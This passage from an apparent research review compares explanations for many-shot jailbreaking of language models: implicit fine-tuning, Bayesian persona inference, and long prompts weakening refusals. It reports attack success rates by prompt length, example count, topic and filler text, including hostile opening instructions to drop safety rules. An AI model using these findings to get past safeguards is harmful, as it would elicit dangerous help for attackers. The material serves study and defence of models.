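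The formula also has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit many smooth, falling curves. Rival formulas exist, including one from a Bayesian account of the same learning. Some similarity between the curves is also likely because models pick up the style and length of the examples in both cases, even if their willingness to do harm changes in some other way.

The match is still evidence for the view, because the results could have gone against it. Misconduct could have appeared abruptly after a certain number of examples, or the curve could have flattened once the prompt became obviously suspicious, but neither happened in the range that Anthropic's team tested. Anyone who proposes a special process for bad conduct has to explain why it responds to extra examples so much like ordinary learning, and why its speed barely changes with the category of harm or the labels on the speakers.

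If models copy bad conduct through the same process they use to learn other tasks from a prompt, the copying will be hard to prevent. Anil and colleagues warn that a change which stops a model from learning harmful patterns may also weaken its ability to learn useful ones. The curves make that concern reasonable, but they don't show that the two abilities are inseparable.

### The prompt as temporary fine-tuning

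Kejia Chen and colleagues proposed a more specific version of the view in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They argue that harmful examples in a prompt affect a model in the same way as fine-tuning on those examples, except that the effect ends when the prompt is removed. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually by gradient descent. For each example, the training software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the example's answer. These effects together are the gradient, which the software uses to adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

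Chen and colleagues first tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations at the prompt's last token. They plotted these on two axes that captured most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless requests. After one example, the request lay among the harmful ones, and the models refused it. It moved steadily as the number of examples grew, and after 16 it lay among the harmless ones.

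This suggests that each example contributes to a gradual change, which fits the smooth curves in Anthropic's results, but it doesn't show what causes the change. Chen and colleagues report no test with harmless examples of the same length, so prompt length could explain part of the drift. A map with two axes also leaves out most of what happens in a model with thousands of activations at each token.

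Their explanation of the drift builds on *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), which shows that changing a model's weights can have the same effect as adding a prompt. Suppose one part of a model multiplies its input by a weight of 2. Its input is 3 without the prompt and 4.5 with it, so the prompt raises the output from 6 to 9. Removing the prompt and raising the weight to 3 would also give 9. Dherin and colleagues derived the smallest such change for a layer with many weights, and checked on a ten-layer model that it gives almost exactly the same output as the prompt does.

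The next step in the argument treats the change as the result of training on the harmful examples. Chen and colleagues write the shift in the activations for a request x as

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σᵢ ∇Z(x) ∇Lᵢ

N is the number of examples, ∇Lᵢ is the gradient for example i, and η is the size of the training step. ∇Z(x) describes how the activations for the request respond to small changes in the weights. The activations move as they would if each example had pushed the weights in the direction that makes its harmful answer more likely, and the weights had changed by the average of these pushes. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it treats the effect of a small change as proportional to the size of the change.

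Chen and colleagues conclude from this that a model reading the prompt is "structurally isomorphic" to one fine-tuned on the examples. The conclusion doesn't follow, because their derivation assumes what it was meant to show, that the prompt acts like training. They define the activations after reading the prompt as those that a training step would produce, then calculate the effect of a small step. The calculation shows only how activations move if that assumption holds.

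The formula also fits poorly with the observation it was meant to explain. It averages the gradients over the examples, and the average of 16 similar gradients is about the same as one of them. If η stays fixed, the predicted shift is therefore no larger after 16 similar examples than after one, but the measured drift kept growing. Adding the gradients instead would solve this, and Chen and colleagues do use a sum in their equation for actual fine-tuning. With hundreds of examples, however, the sum could easily become too large for an approximation that holds only for small changes.

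The result from Dherin and colleagues cannot fill the gap. They point out that any sequence of weight changes can be written as gradient descent if one chooses a suitable measure of error at each step. Their formula holds for every prompt, including prompts with no examples, and even for an untrained model with random weights. The replacement weights also depend on the request, whereas fine-tuning produces a single set that is used for all later requests. In the invented case above, if another request raised the input from 5 to 6, the matching weight would be 2.4 instead of 3.

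Dherin and colleagues found a close match between their calculated changes and real fine-tuning, but only in a model trained to fit simple numerical relationships. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the theory to more realistic model designs and tested it on the same kind of problem. Neither result shows that a chat model reading harmful answers undergoes anything like fine-tuning.

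Experiments with LLaMA-7B are evidence against an exact equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) gave the model up to eight examples of a task, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. Basic gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Changing the order in the prompt did affect the model's predictions, and it had a larger effect than changing the order under variants of gradient descent that process examples one at a time. The two methods also favoured different words. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis", but Chen and colleagues cite the paper as if it supported their account.

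Order matters in Chen and colleagues' own results too. Their defence, which is based on the theory, adds one example of a refusal to the prompt, and it works far better when the example is at the end than at the beginning. A plain sum or average of gradients would not predict that difference. They acknowledge as a limitation that the theory is an approximation that leaves out some details of how models work, which is a weaker claim than equivalence.

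A looser comparison with fine-tuning may still be useful, especially for short prompts. In their experiments with invented languages, Ghosh and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning gave similar patterns of probabilities while a model had only partly learned a language, but the patterns diverged as more examples improved the model's performance. If the same is true of harmful examples, the comparison will be least reliable for the long prompts that make many-shot jailbreaking effective. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on the examples from a many-shot prompt and comparing the change in its activations with the drift that the prompt causes. Chen and colleagues do not report that comparison.

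## The view that examples tell the model which character to play

Another explanation is that a model uses the examples in its prompt as evidence about which character is speaking. Doctors, swindlers, novelists and internet trolls all contributed to its training text, and to predict their writing well, the model must be able to continue text in any of their voices. The prompt is its main clue to which voice comes next. On this view, when a prompt contains invented exchanges in which an assistant helps with crimes, the model continues as that kind of assistant would, using what it learned about such characters in training.

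*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a recent version of the idea, describes pre-training as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and post-training as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. According to the summary in *R²A* (2026), a paper on how models adopt assigned personas, the conversation also affects which persona the model expresses. A many-shot prompt could therefore work by supplying enough evidence of a different character to outweigh post-training.

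If examples are evidence about which character to play, researchers can use probability theory to predict how quickly a model's answers should change as examples are added. They can test this view by comparing the prediction with the change they measure.

### Origins in a theory of in-context learning

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) traces the mathematics of this view to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), by Xie, Liang and colleagues. They treated learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference, which means revising the probabilities of several hypotheses as evidence arrives. They supposed that every document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that governs which words tend to follow which. A model that can work out the concept from the words so far predicts the next words better.

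Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". The most likely concept behind this text is a biography, where a nationality often follows a name, so the model answers "Polish". The prompt is still an odd document, because real biographies don't jump from Einstein to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can find the right concept anyway if each example adds more information about it than the odd jumps take away. With unlimited examples, its predictions then become as accurate as possible.

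The proof assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly and that a simple random process generated the text. It also assumes that the concept in the prompt is one of those used to generate the training text. Xie and colleagues tested the last assumption with small models and artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy improved with more examples, up to 64, but the models failed when the prompt followed a concept absent from training. The models also failed to learn from examples when all the training documents shared one concept.

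None of this concerned bad conduct, and the concepts in the theory are patterns of text rather than people. Extending the theory to characters is natural because a speaker's character helps shape a text, but the extension needs its own evidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds

Wei and colleagues' account of few-shot attacks, in which each harmful example multiplies the odds of a harmful source of text, is an application of Bayes' rule. The same rule works for a model that could be playing only two characters, one harmful and one safe. The odds of the harmful character are its probability divided by the probability of the safe one. Examples turn the prior odds, which apply before the model reads them, into posterior odds:

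posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

L₁ is the likelihood ratio of the first example, or how many times more likely the harmful character is to produce it than the safe character. If this ratio is 2 for every example, each one doubles the odds in favor of the harmful character.

If the prior odds of the harmful character are 1 to 10,000 and each example doubles them, 13 examples multiply the odds by 8,192, which makes the two characters about equally likely. With prior odds of 1 to 100 million, this takes about 27 examples. A developer who made the harmful character 10,000 times rarer would therefore only roughly double the number of examples an attacker needs.

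Claude 2.0 took more examples than this to change its behavior. After 32, it still gave harmful answers to fewer than one in five requests. Its prior odds may have been lower, or each example may have been weaker evidence. Each example may also add less evidence than the one before, because similar examples are weaker evidence than independent ones, just as one witness repeating a story is less convincing than several who agree.

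If the number of doublings grows only as the square root of the number of examples, the attacker needs the square of the earlier number of examples. Overcoming prior odds of 1 to 10,000 then takes about 177 examples, and overcoming odds of 1 to 100 million takes about 706. The table gives the probability of the harmful character in three hypothetical cases.

| Examples | Prior odds 1 to 10,000, full evidence | Prior odds 1 to 10,000, square-root evidence | Prior odds 1 to 100 million, square-root evidence |
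|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.04% | 0.000004% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 0.16% | 0.00002% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 2.5% | 0.0003% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 86.8% | 0.07% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97.7% |

In each case the probability climbs quickly as the odds pass one to one, then levels off near 100 percent.

A reasoner who applied Bayes' rule and treated the examples as independent would count each one in full, so the rule alone does not produce square-root growth. The slower growth must have another cause, such as overlap between the examples or some limit on how models combine them.

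### When a long enough prompt must succeed

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used this reasoning to prove that some prompts must defeat a model's safety training. Like Wei and colleagues, they write the model as a mixture, here of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P(text) = λ P₋(text) + (1 − λ) P₊(text)

The weight λ is the prior probability of the ill-behaved component. A score from −1 to +1 rates how good or bad each sentence is on some kind of behaviour, such as politeness. Wolf and colleagues assume that the ill-behaved component's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They then prove that a suitable prompt can bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε, however small ε is. The prompt needs at most this many sentences:

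n = (1/β) × [ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Here β is the minimum average evidence that each further sentence supplies when the ill-behaved component writes the prompt. The formula measures evidence in natural logarithms, so doubling the odds counts as 0.69. Because λ appears only inside a logarithm, even a huge reduction in λ lengthens the required prompt only modestly.

The paper's abstract states the result for any behaviour the model has some chance of showing, "within the limits of this framework". Splitting a model into two components assumes very little, since one can divide any mixture of text sources into better and worse groups. The stronger assumptions are that the worse component stays bad after every possible prompt, and that its sentences keep providing evidence against the better one. A model might have a small chance of producing one vile sentence without containing a component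 that would continue in the same way. The theorem wouldn't apply to that behaviour, so it doesn't show that a long prompt can bring out everything a model is capable of.

Wolf and colleagues also show that a weaker assumption is enough. The evidence from each sentence can shrink towards zero, as long as the total keeps growing without limit. If the evidence per sentence shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the total grows as √n, as in the slower cases in the table. If the total levelled off, a model with a small enough λ could resist prompts of any length. In practice, the prompt must also fit in the context window, so a guarantee that requires a longer one is no use to an attacker.

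Another of their theorems covers conversations in which the model writes its own replies. Its good replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more to overcome them. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes the assistant's replies too, so the prompt lacks this evidence.

Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 13B chat fine-tuned to express disagreeable attitudes. When they prompted the original model with the copy's text, the original became disagreeable after roughly three sentences, close to the number from their fitted curve. An opening instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

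They estimated β at between 5 and 20 across the models and behaviours they tested. Even at 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 150, which is why so few sentences were enough. We probably can't infer much from these estimates about requests for criminal help, because expressing a disagreeable attitude is a much milder failure, and text from a specially trained stand-in may be easier to recognise than anything the original model contains.

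The same method gave a β about one-fifth as large for the base model as for the chat model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad conduct rarer but also more distinctive, so that each example of it has a larger effect.

### A formula that includes the prior

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula from Bayes' rule to compare with the power law that Anthropic's team had fitted. For two characters, the probability of a harmful answer after n examples is

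P(n) = [λ p^(vn+1) + (1 − λ) q^(vn+1)] / [λ p^(vn) + (1 − λ) q^(vn)]

The harmful character gives such an answer with probability p, and the safe character gives it with probability q. The number v adjusts for how informative each example is. The whole expression is an average of p and q, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two characters.

Suppose p is 0.8, q is 0.4 and v is 1, so that each example doubles the odds. If λ is one in 10,000, the probability of the answer starts close to 0.4, reaches about 0.6 after 13 examples and approaches 0.8 with more examples. The derivation assumes identical examples, but real ones differ.

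This formula and the power law differ most in long prompts. Once the harmful character is clearly the most likely one, each further example in this case halves the remaining doubt, so the negative log-likelihood approaches its limit much faster than it would under a power law. Averaged over many requests with different prior odds, it would fall more gradually, which makes the formula and the power law harder to tell apart in practice.

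Arora and colleagues first compared the formulas on small models trained on the kind of artificial text Xie and colleagues had designed. They measured the typical error as a fraction of the average probability. When they fitted whole curves, the errors were almost equal, at 0.028 for the Bayesian formula and 0.027 for the power law. When they fitted only the first 5 percent of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had a smaller error, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law.

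The Bayesian formula lost that advantage when only the first 10, 20 or 50 percent of the curve was available for fitting. The power law was then slightly more accurate on average across the model sizes. A better reason to take the Bayesian formula seriously is that some of its fitted values matched known facts about the toy models. Their training text contained five patterns in equal shares, and the fitted priors were roughly equal too.

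The researchers then tested seven instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. No formula was clearly best, and all of them fitted harmful requests much worse than questions about malevolent traits. The Bayesian formula's error was at most 0.11 on the trait questions, but ranged from 0.19 to 1.21 on harmful requests, depending on the model. An error above 1 means that the typical miss was larger than the average probability. For harmful requests, the researchers measured only the probability of a fixed opening phrase, which is weak evidence of whether a useful answer would follow.

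Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior probability of the harmful answers and of three malevolent traits. With enough examples, the posterior probability of the bad behaviour still levelled off at a high value in both versions. They concluded that tuning changes how likely the model is to begin misbehaving, but not how well it learns misconduct from a prompt.

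Their fitted numbers are less tidy than that conclusion. Here is how two of them changed.

| Behaviour | v before tuning | v after tuning | p before tuning | p after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

If tuning had changed only the prior, v and p would have stayed about the same, but v more than doubled for harmful requests and fell by more than half for the traits. v alone doesn't measure the speed of learning, because the evidence in an example also depends on the ratio of p to q. Still, this comparison, which covers one fairly small model, doesn't give enough support to the claim that tuning changes only the prior.

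### Combining examples with steering

A stronger test of the Bayesian view is to change something other than the examples and predict the result. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did this with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. They found each direction by comparing the model's average activations on answers that did and did not fit a persona. They could then steer the model towards or away from the persona and vary how strongly they did so.

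The experiment covered five personas. Three had the malevolent traits of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and the others rejected morality or believed life has no meaning. Each prompt held up to 128 yes/no questions with answers that fitted the persona, followed by a new question on the same theme. The fitting answer was "yes" for half the questions in each set and "no" for the rest, so a model could not succeed by repeating one word.

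Bigelow and colleagues predicted that examples and steering would have separate effects on the logarithm of the odds, which one could add together:

ln(odds) = b + s·m + g·n^(1−a)

The starting point b represents the prior, m is the strength of steering, and s is the effect of each unit of steering. The last term is the evidence from n examples, scaled by g. Because the steering term is the same at every prompt length, Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior.

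The exponent 1 − a makes later examples count for less. If a is 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples. In the earlier case with prior odds of 1 to 10,000, this puts the turning point at 177 examples. Steering that multiplied the prior odds by 16 would lower it to about 86, and equally strong steering in the other direction would raise it to about 299.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved much as predicted. The probability of an answer that fit the persona rose along an S-shaped curve as examples accumulated, and steering moved the turning point earlier or later. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples.

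The researchers fitted the formula using the full range of prompt lengths but left out some steering strengths, then used those strengths to produce these figures. The correlation therefore shows that the formula can fill in results for untested steering strengths. Arora and colleagues fitted the start of a curve and predicted the rest, which is closer to testing whether the effect of a few examples can be used to predict the effect of hundreds.

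Very strong steering pushed the answers back towards chance, even in long prompts, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Predicting the combined effect of two interventions is still an achievement, because one could have weakened or cancelled the other in ways that the formula doesn't allow.

### Whether good predictions reveal a character

The fit could be good even if a model has not worked out who is speaking, because the formula has four adjustable numbers and other processes could also produce an S-shaped curve. The data show only that two effects add together on a particular scale, and the labels "prior" and "evidence" come from the theory. Bigelow and colleagues also based the idea that later examples count for less on the power law seen in earlier experiments, so the fit does not independently support that idea.

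One of their own tests shows that the formula isn't specific to characters. They gave the model sentences about finance and had it learn altered meanings for the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". This task has a rule to learn but no obvious character to play. The formula predicted the results almost as well as it had for the personas, with a correlation of 0.96. For traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87.

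Models also depart from strict Bayesian reasoning. If the order of a set of observations carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift on average when it treats its own predictions as new data. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) concluded that it is not, because language models broke this rule and their uncertainty failed to shrink as it should when they received more data. The order of examples also matters too much. In the toy models that Xie and colleagues trained, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent.

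These failures count against an exact theory, but an approximate one could still predict average behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over many prompts and report that it describes those averages better than it describes individual results. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it, because other formulas fit equally well.

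*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) examines how a model adjusts to a new speaker. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct what it thinks about when it looks at the stars, and told it to answer as a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. They then measured how surprising the answers were to the same model without those instructions. Over the first 20 tokens, surprise was two to three times as high as with the instructions, but the gap had narrowed by token 80.

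That is what we would expect if the model gradually inferred that a pirate was speaking, but also if it picked up pirate vocabulary and sentence rhythms without representing a pirate at all. The paper calls the Bayesian reading speculative.

A better test of the character view is how far the effect spreads. People who give reckless financial advice may be careless about other things, so a model that infers it should play such a person should change its answers on other subjects too. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but several other models did not. Examples of discrimination also failed to make Claude 2.0 help with deception, which is evidence against the idea that it inferred a generally wicked character.

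Bigelow and colleagues tested each persona only with questions on its own theme, so their results don't show how far the change spread. A useful experiment would add examples of one trait to the prompt and track several others. If the model is inferring a whole character, related traits should begin to change at about the same prompt length, while traits the character doesn't imply should stay the same. Researchers could also describe a criminal's life without showing any crimes and check whether this has the same effect as examples of misconduct.

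### A rival explanation or another level of description

This view is largely compatible with the task-learning view because the two explain different things. Bayes' rule describes what a system should conclude from evidence, while attention heads that copy patterns or represent tasks are a proposed mechanism for reaching that conclusion. Bigelow and colleagues draw the same distinction when they present the Bayesian account as a theory of behaviour and leave open how a model does the updating. The same heads could supply the evidence for a character in one prompt and for a translation task in another.

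The hidden concept in Xie and colleagues' theory can equally be a task or a character. "Answer as a psychopath would" is both a rule that a model could learn from examples and a description of a speaker. The two views therefore predict the same curve for the same prompt, so better curve-fitting will not show which is right.

They do differ if the character view means that a model only selects from a fixed list. The toy models in Xie and colleagues' experiments seemed to work this way, since they failed on concepts absent from training. Larger models can do more. Gao and Gao's models learned to call unpleasant experiences "bar", and Ghosh and colleagues' models learned invented languages from strings in a prompt. It seems very unlikely that either rule was already on such a list.

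A defender could reply that models combine familiar parts into new hypotheses. Xie and colleagues propose something similar, that a model could apply general operations, such as copying, to unfamiliar content. But if the hypotheses include every rule a model could build from familiar parts, they cover almost anything it could learn, and selecting among them would be very hard to distinguish from learning.

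The character view is most useful where its predictions differ from those of ordinary task learning. Besides the spread to other traits, it implies that some examples should matter far more than others. A reply that almost nobody but a sadist would write has a very high likelihood ratio, so it could outweigh dozens of replies that are merely rude. Simple pattern copying would depend more on how many examples share a pattern. Researchers could test this by keeping the number and length of the examples fixed and varying only how much each one reveals about the speaker. Both research teams' formulas account for how many examples a prompt holds but not for what each one reveals, so their fits don't test this prediction.

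## The view that long prompts weaken refusals whatever they contain

A third view is that the length of the prompt matters more than its content, whereas the task-learning and character views both assume that a model misbehaves because of what the examples in its prompt show. Kim, Lee and colleagues conclude in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that context length is the main factor in whether a many-shot attack works. In their tests, models complied with harmful requests after harmless questions and answers, and even after meaningless text.

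If long prompts weaken refusals whatever they contain, many-shot jailbreaking reveals much less about copying than it seems to. An attacker could also evade a filter for harmful examples by filling the prompt with harmless text.

### How Kim and colleagues tested length

The main tests covered six instruction-tuned models: Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7, 14 and 72 billion). The prompts ran up to 128,000 tokens, the most these models are designed to handle. Each prompt had an opening instruction, then the text being tested, then one of 50 harmful requests. Kim and colleagues dropped any requests that models answered when asked directly, so that only clearly harmful ones remained.

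They ran each test five times, shuffling the examples for each run. GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful. When tested on 500 sample answers from existing datasets, it was right on 96 percent of them.

One of the three opening instructions asked the model to be helpful, and the other two were hostile and told it to drop its safety rules. All the comparisons of different content used one of the hostile instructions, so they did not test whether content matters under the helpful one.

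### Many short examples or a few long ones

To separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of examples, Kim and colleagues made three sets of harmful examples that each filled the 128,000 tokens: 128 long examples, 512 of medium length and 2,048 short ones. The table gives the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 70B, with the number of examples in brackets.

| Approximate length in tokens | Long examples | Medium examples | Short examples |
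|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6% (8) | 2% (32) | 68% (128) |
| 16,000 | 2% (16) | 1% (64) | 54% (256) |
| 32,000 | 2% (32) | 4% (128) | 23% (512) |
| 64,000 | 3% (64) | 4% (256) | 31% (1,024) |
| 128,000 | 88% (128) | 85% (512) | 80% (2,048) |

At full length, the three sets worked about equally well, although one had 16 times as many examples as another. With 128 examples, the success rate was 68, 4 or 88 percent depending on how long the examples were, so their number does not determine the result.

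At 8,000 tokens, the rate was 2 percent with one set and 68 percent with another, so length does not determine it either. The case for length depends mostly on the last row, where the prompt reaches the model's limit and the rate jumps for every set. Qwen 2.5 7B also had high rates at that length, from 64 to 92 percent, but the other four models stayed below 15 percent.

A sudden change at the limit could mean that the model is breaking down generally. GPT-4o was instructed mainly to judge whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so it may have counted some confused replies as harmful. It could have made this mistake even though it was accurate on sample answers from existing datasets.

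### Harmless and meaningless text

Kim and colleagues then changed what filled the prompt. These are the success rates at 128,000 tokens for the two models most vulnerable at that length.

| Text in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 85% | 87% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 33% | 71% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 68% | 50% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 79% | 4% |
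| One harmless example, repeated | 85% | 8% |
| Essays | 15% | 68% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 76% | 10% |
| Meaningless prose | 95% | 18% |

Llama 3.1 70B complied with nearly every request that followed lorem ipsum, the meaningless imitation Latin that designers use as placeholder text. Neither copying view easily explains this result, because the text showed no assistant and no bad conduct. Something other than imitation must be involved, at least with this opening instruction.

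But the table is also evidence against the claim that content hardly matters. Though every prompt was about the same length, the rates for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 15 to 95 percent. The ranking of the prompts was also quite different for Qwen 2.5 7B, which resisted the meaningless text and was vulnerable to the essays.

Longer prompts sometimes made attacks less successful. With essays, the success rate for Llama 3.1 70B peaked at 91 percent at about 8,000 tokens and fell to 15 percent at 128,000. Kim and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the model is vulnerable at short prompt lengths, the attack becomes less effective as the prompt grows, and its success rate rises again near the context limit. In a separate test of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model, repeating a single harmful example lowered the success rate from 14 percent with no examples to 1 percent with 512 copies.

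Harmless examples had their largest advantage over harmful ones in short prompts. After eight examples, or roughly 2,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 90 percent of requests if the examples were harmless and 4 percent if they were harmful. A single harmless example raised the rate from 3 to 83 percent. Length cannot have caused that rise, because a prompt with one question and answer is short. The paper says that harmless examples worked better in Llama models at every length, but in its own figures for the 70B model, harmful ones worked better from 128 examples onwards.

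The choice of example also seems to matter. The tests with repetition appear to have used a different example in each of the five runs. In those tests, one harmful example had an average success rate of 32 percent against Llama 3.1 70B, with a standard deviation of 31 points. The main tests shuffled the same examples, so they would not reveal that kind of variation.

### The effect of the opening instruction

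A hostile instruction alone succeeded on only 3 percent of requests to Llama 3.1 70B, but it may have become much more effective when followed by text that showed an assistant answering questions.

With the ordinary instruction, the early weak point mostly disappeared. Llama 3.1 70B gave almost no harmful answers with up to 64 harmful examples and complied with at most 6 percent of requests with 128 or 256. With 512, its rate jumped to 78 percent and Qwen 2.5 7B's reached 92 percent, while the two smaller Llama models stayed at zero. Kim and colleagues report these results only for harmful examples, so their experiments don't show that harmless or meaningless text would break down a model's refusals without an instruction to ignore its rules.

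Harmless examples may also affect a model through their content. They show an assistant that answers every question, and a model could pick up that habit. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that models develop a general tendency to respond whatever the content. This would be a kind of learning from examples, so it would support the task-learning view better than the view that length alone weakens refusals. But it could not explain the result for meaningless prose, which contains no answers.

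The base version of Llama 3.1 8B behaved as both copying views predict. Harmful examples made it more likely to give harmful answers, while harmless ones had little effect. In the instruction-tuned version, the attack with harmful examples was weaker and the one with harmless examples was stronger. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, so the model may have learned to treat a series of harmful examples as a sign of an attack. That would help explain why harmless examples often worked better than harmful ones against the finished Llama models.

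### A direct comparison of harmful and harmless examples

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested whether models treat examples of an assistant helpfully answering harmful requests as interchangeable with examples of it helpfully answering harmless ones. They held the total number of examples fixed, at between 4 and 128, and varied the share with harmful requests from none to all. They also cut every example to at most 2,000 characters, which limited differences in length.

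In three of the four models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B), compliance with new harmful requests generally rose with the share of harmful examples in the prompt. This share had a statistically significant effect with just four examples. It should have made no difference if only length mattered, or if models learned only to answer everything. The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, rarely complied whatever the share.

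Dai and Patel then kept the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones, which made the prompts longer. They summarised the results with the formula

ln(odds of compliance) = β₀ + β₁ ln(H + 1) + β₂ ln(B + 1)

H is the number of harmful examples and B is the number of harmless ones. If longer prompts weakened refusals whatever they contained, β₂, the coefficient on the B term, would be positive. It was −0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.20 for Gemma 4, so adding 31 harmless examples would cut the odds of compliance roughly in half. It was indistinguishable from zero for OLMo and 0.03 for GPT-OSS-20B, a very small positive effect.

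This is strong evidence against a general effect of length, and it comes partly from one of the models that Kim and colleagues had found more vulnerable to harmless examples. The absence of a hostile instruction may explain the difference. The conversation format may matter too, since Dai and Patel presented the examples as real earlier turns. The studies also used different requests and judges.

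The idea that models can learn to answer everything still has some support. An earlier version of OLMo, trained on example answers but not yet on people's preferences between answers, became more likely to help with harmful requests when its prompt contained harmless examples. The later preference training removed this effect.

### What length leaves unexplained

Weakened refusals can't explain why Claude 2.0 insulted people who had asked harmless questions. The view also doesn't easily explain attacks that work in short prompts, such as Wei and colleagues' attack on GPT-4 with 20 examples.

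Liu and colleagues' experiment with reckless advice also counts against this view, because the effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro depended on whether the same advice appeared as an assistant's replies or as documents.

Length may still have influenced some of the evidence for copying. Kim and colleagues point out that the negative log-likelihood tends to fall as a prompt grows, even for ordinary text. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell steadily as they added harmful examples, while the attack success rate stayed near zero. Ackerman and Panickssery found a power law in the same model, so a model can produce this kind of smooth curve and still almost never misbehave. The same concern applies to the drift in activations that Chen and colleagues measured.

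Researchers could distinguish an effect of length from a real change that is still too small to affect the replies by measuring how likely the same harmful answers are after harmless text of equal length. In Claude 2.0, the jailbreak's success rate rose with more examples, and that result does not depend on measures of likelihood.

### The disagreement over varied topics

Anil and colleagues found that examples on several subjects could elicit harmful answers on a new subject, while examples about discrimination alone did not elicit them on deception. Kim and colleagues compared six single-topic sets of examples with a mixed set and found that the mixed set had no consistent advantage. They concluded that the topic of the examples has little influence.

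They attribute the disagreement to where the two teams got their examples. Anil and colleagues generated new ones, while Kim's team took most of theirs from public datasets and used an uncensored model to answer questions that came without answers. Developers often use public datasets in safety training, so the models may already have learned to resist examples like these. If attacks work because their examples are unfamiliar, public ones would be a poor test of whether variety helps.

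The measures also differed. Anil and colleagues relied heavily on the likelihood of harmful answers, which is a more sensitive measure than a success rate based on 50 requests, especially in models that refuse nearly everything.

The comparison of topics also doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the mixed set had 512 examples while each single-topic set had about 800 to 1,020 shorter ones. The teams asked different questions too, since Anil and colleagues looked at one target subject and Kim's team used the same 50 requests for every set.

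The figures at full length don't support the conclusion that topics hardly matter. For Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate was 43 percent with examples about discrimination and between 78 and 100 percent with the other five topics. Discrimination also gave the lowest rate for Qwen 2.5 14B, at 32 percent, and the second lowest for Qwen 2.5 7B. So both studies may show that examples of prejudice carry over poorly to other kinds of harm.

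Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, side with Anil and colleagues. They studied models that take images as well as text, and report that varied examples work better. They explain this by adding a term for overlap to the Bayesian account:

L = L₀ + Σαᵢ − Σβⱼ − Σγᵢⱼ

L is the log odds that the model is in a harmful mode, and L₀ is its value before any examples. Each harmful example adds evidence α, and each harmless one subtracts β. For each pair of harmful examples, γ subtracts the evidence they share, and it is larger when they concern the same subject.

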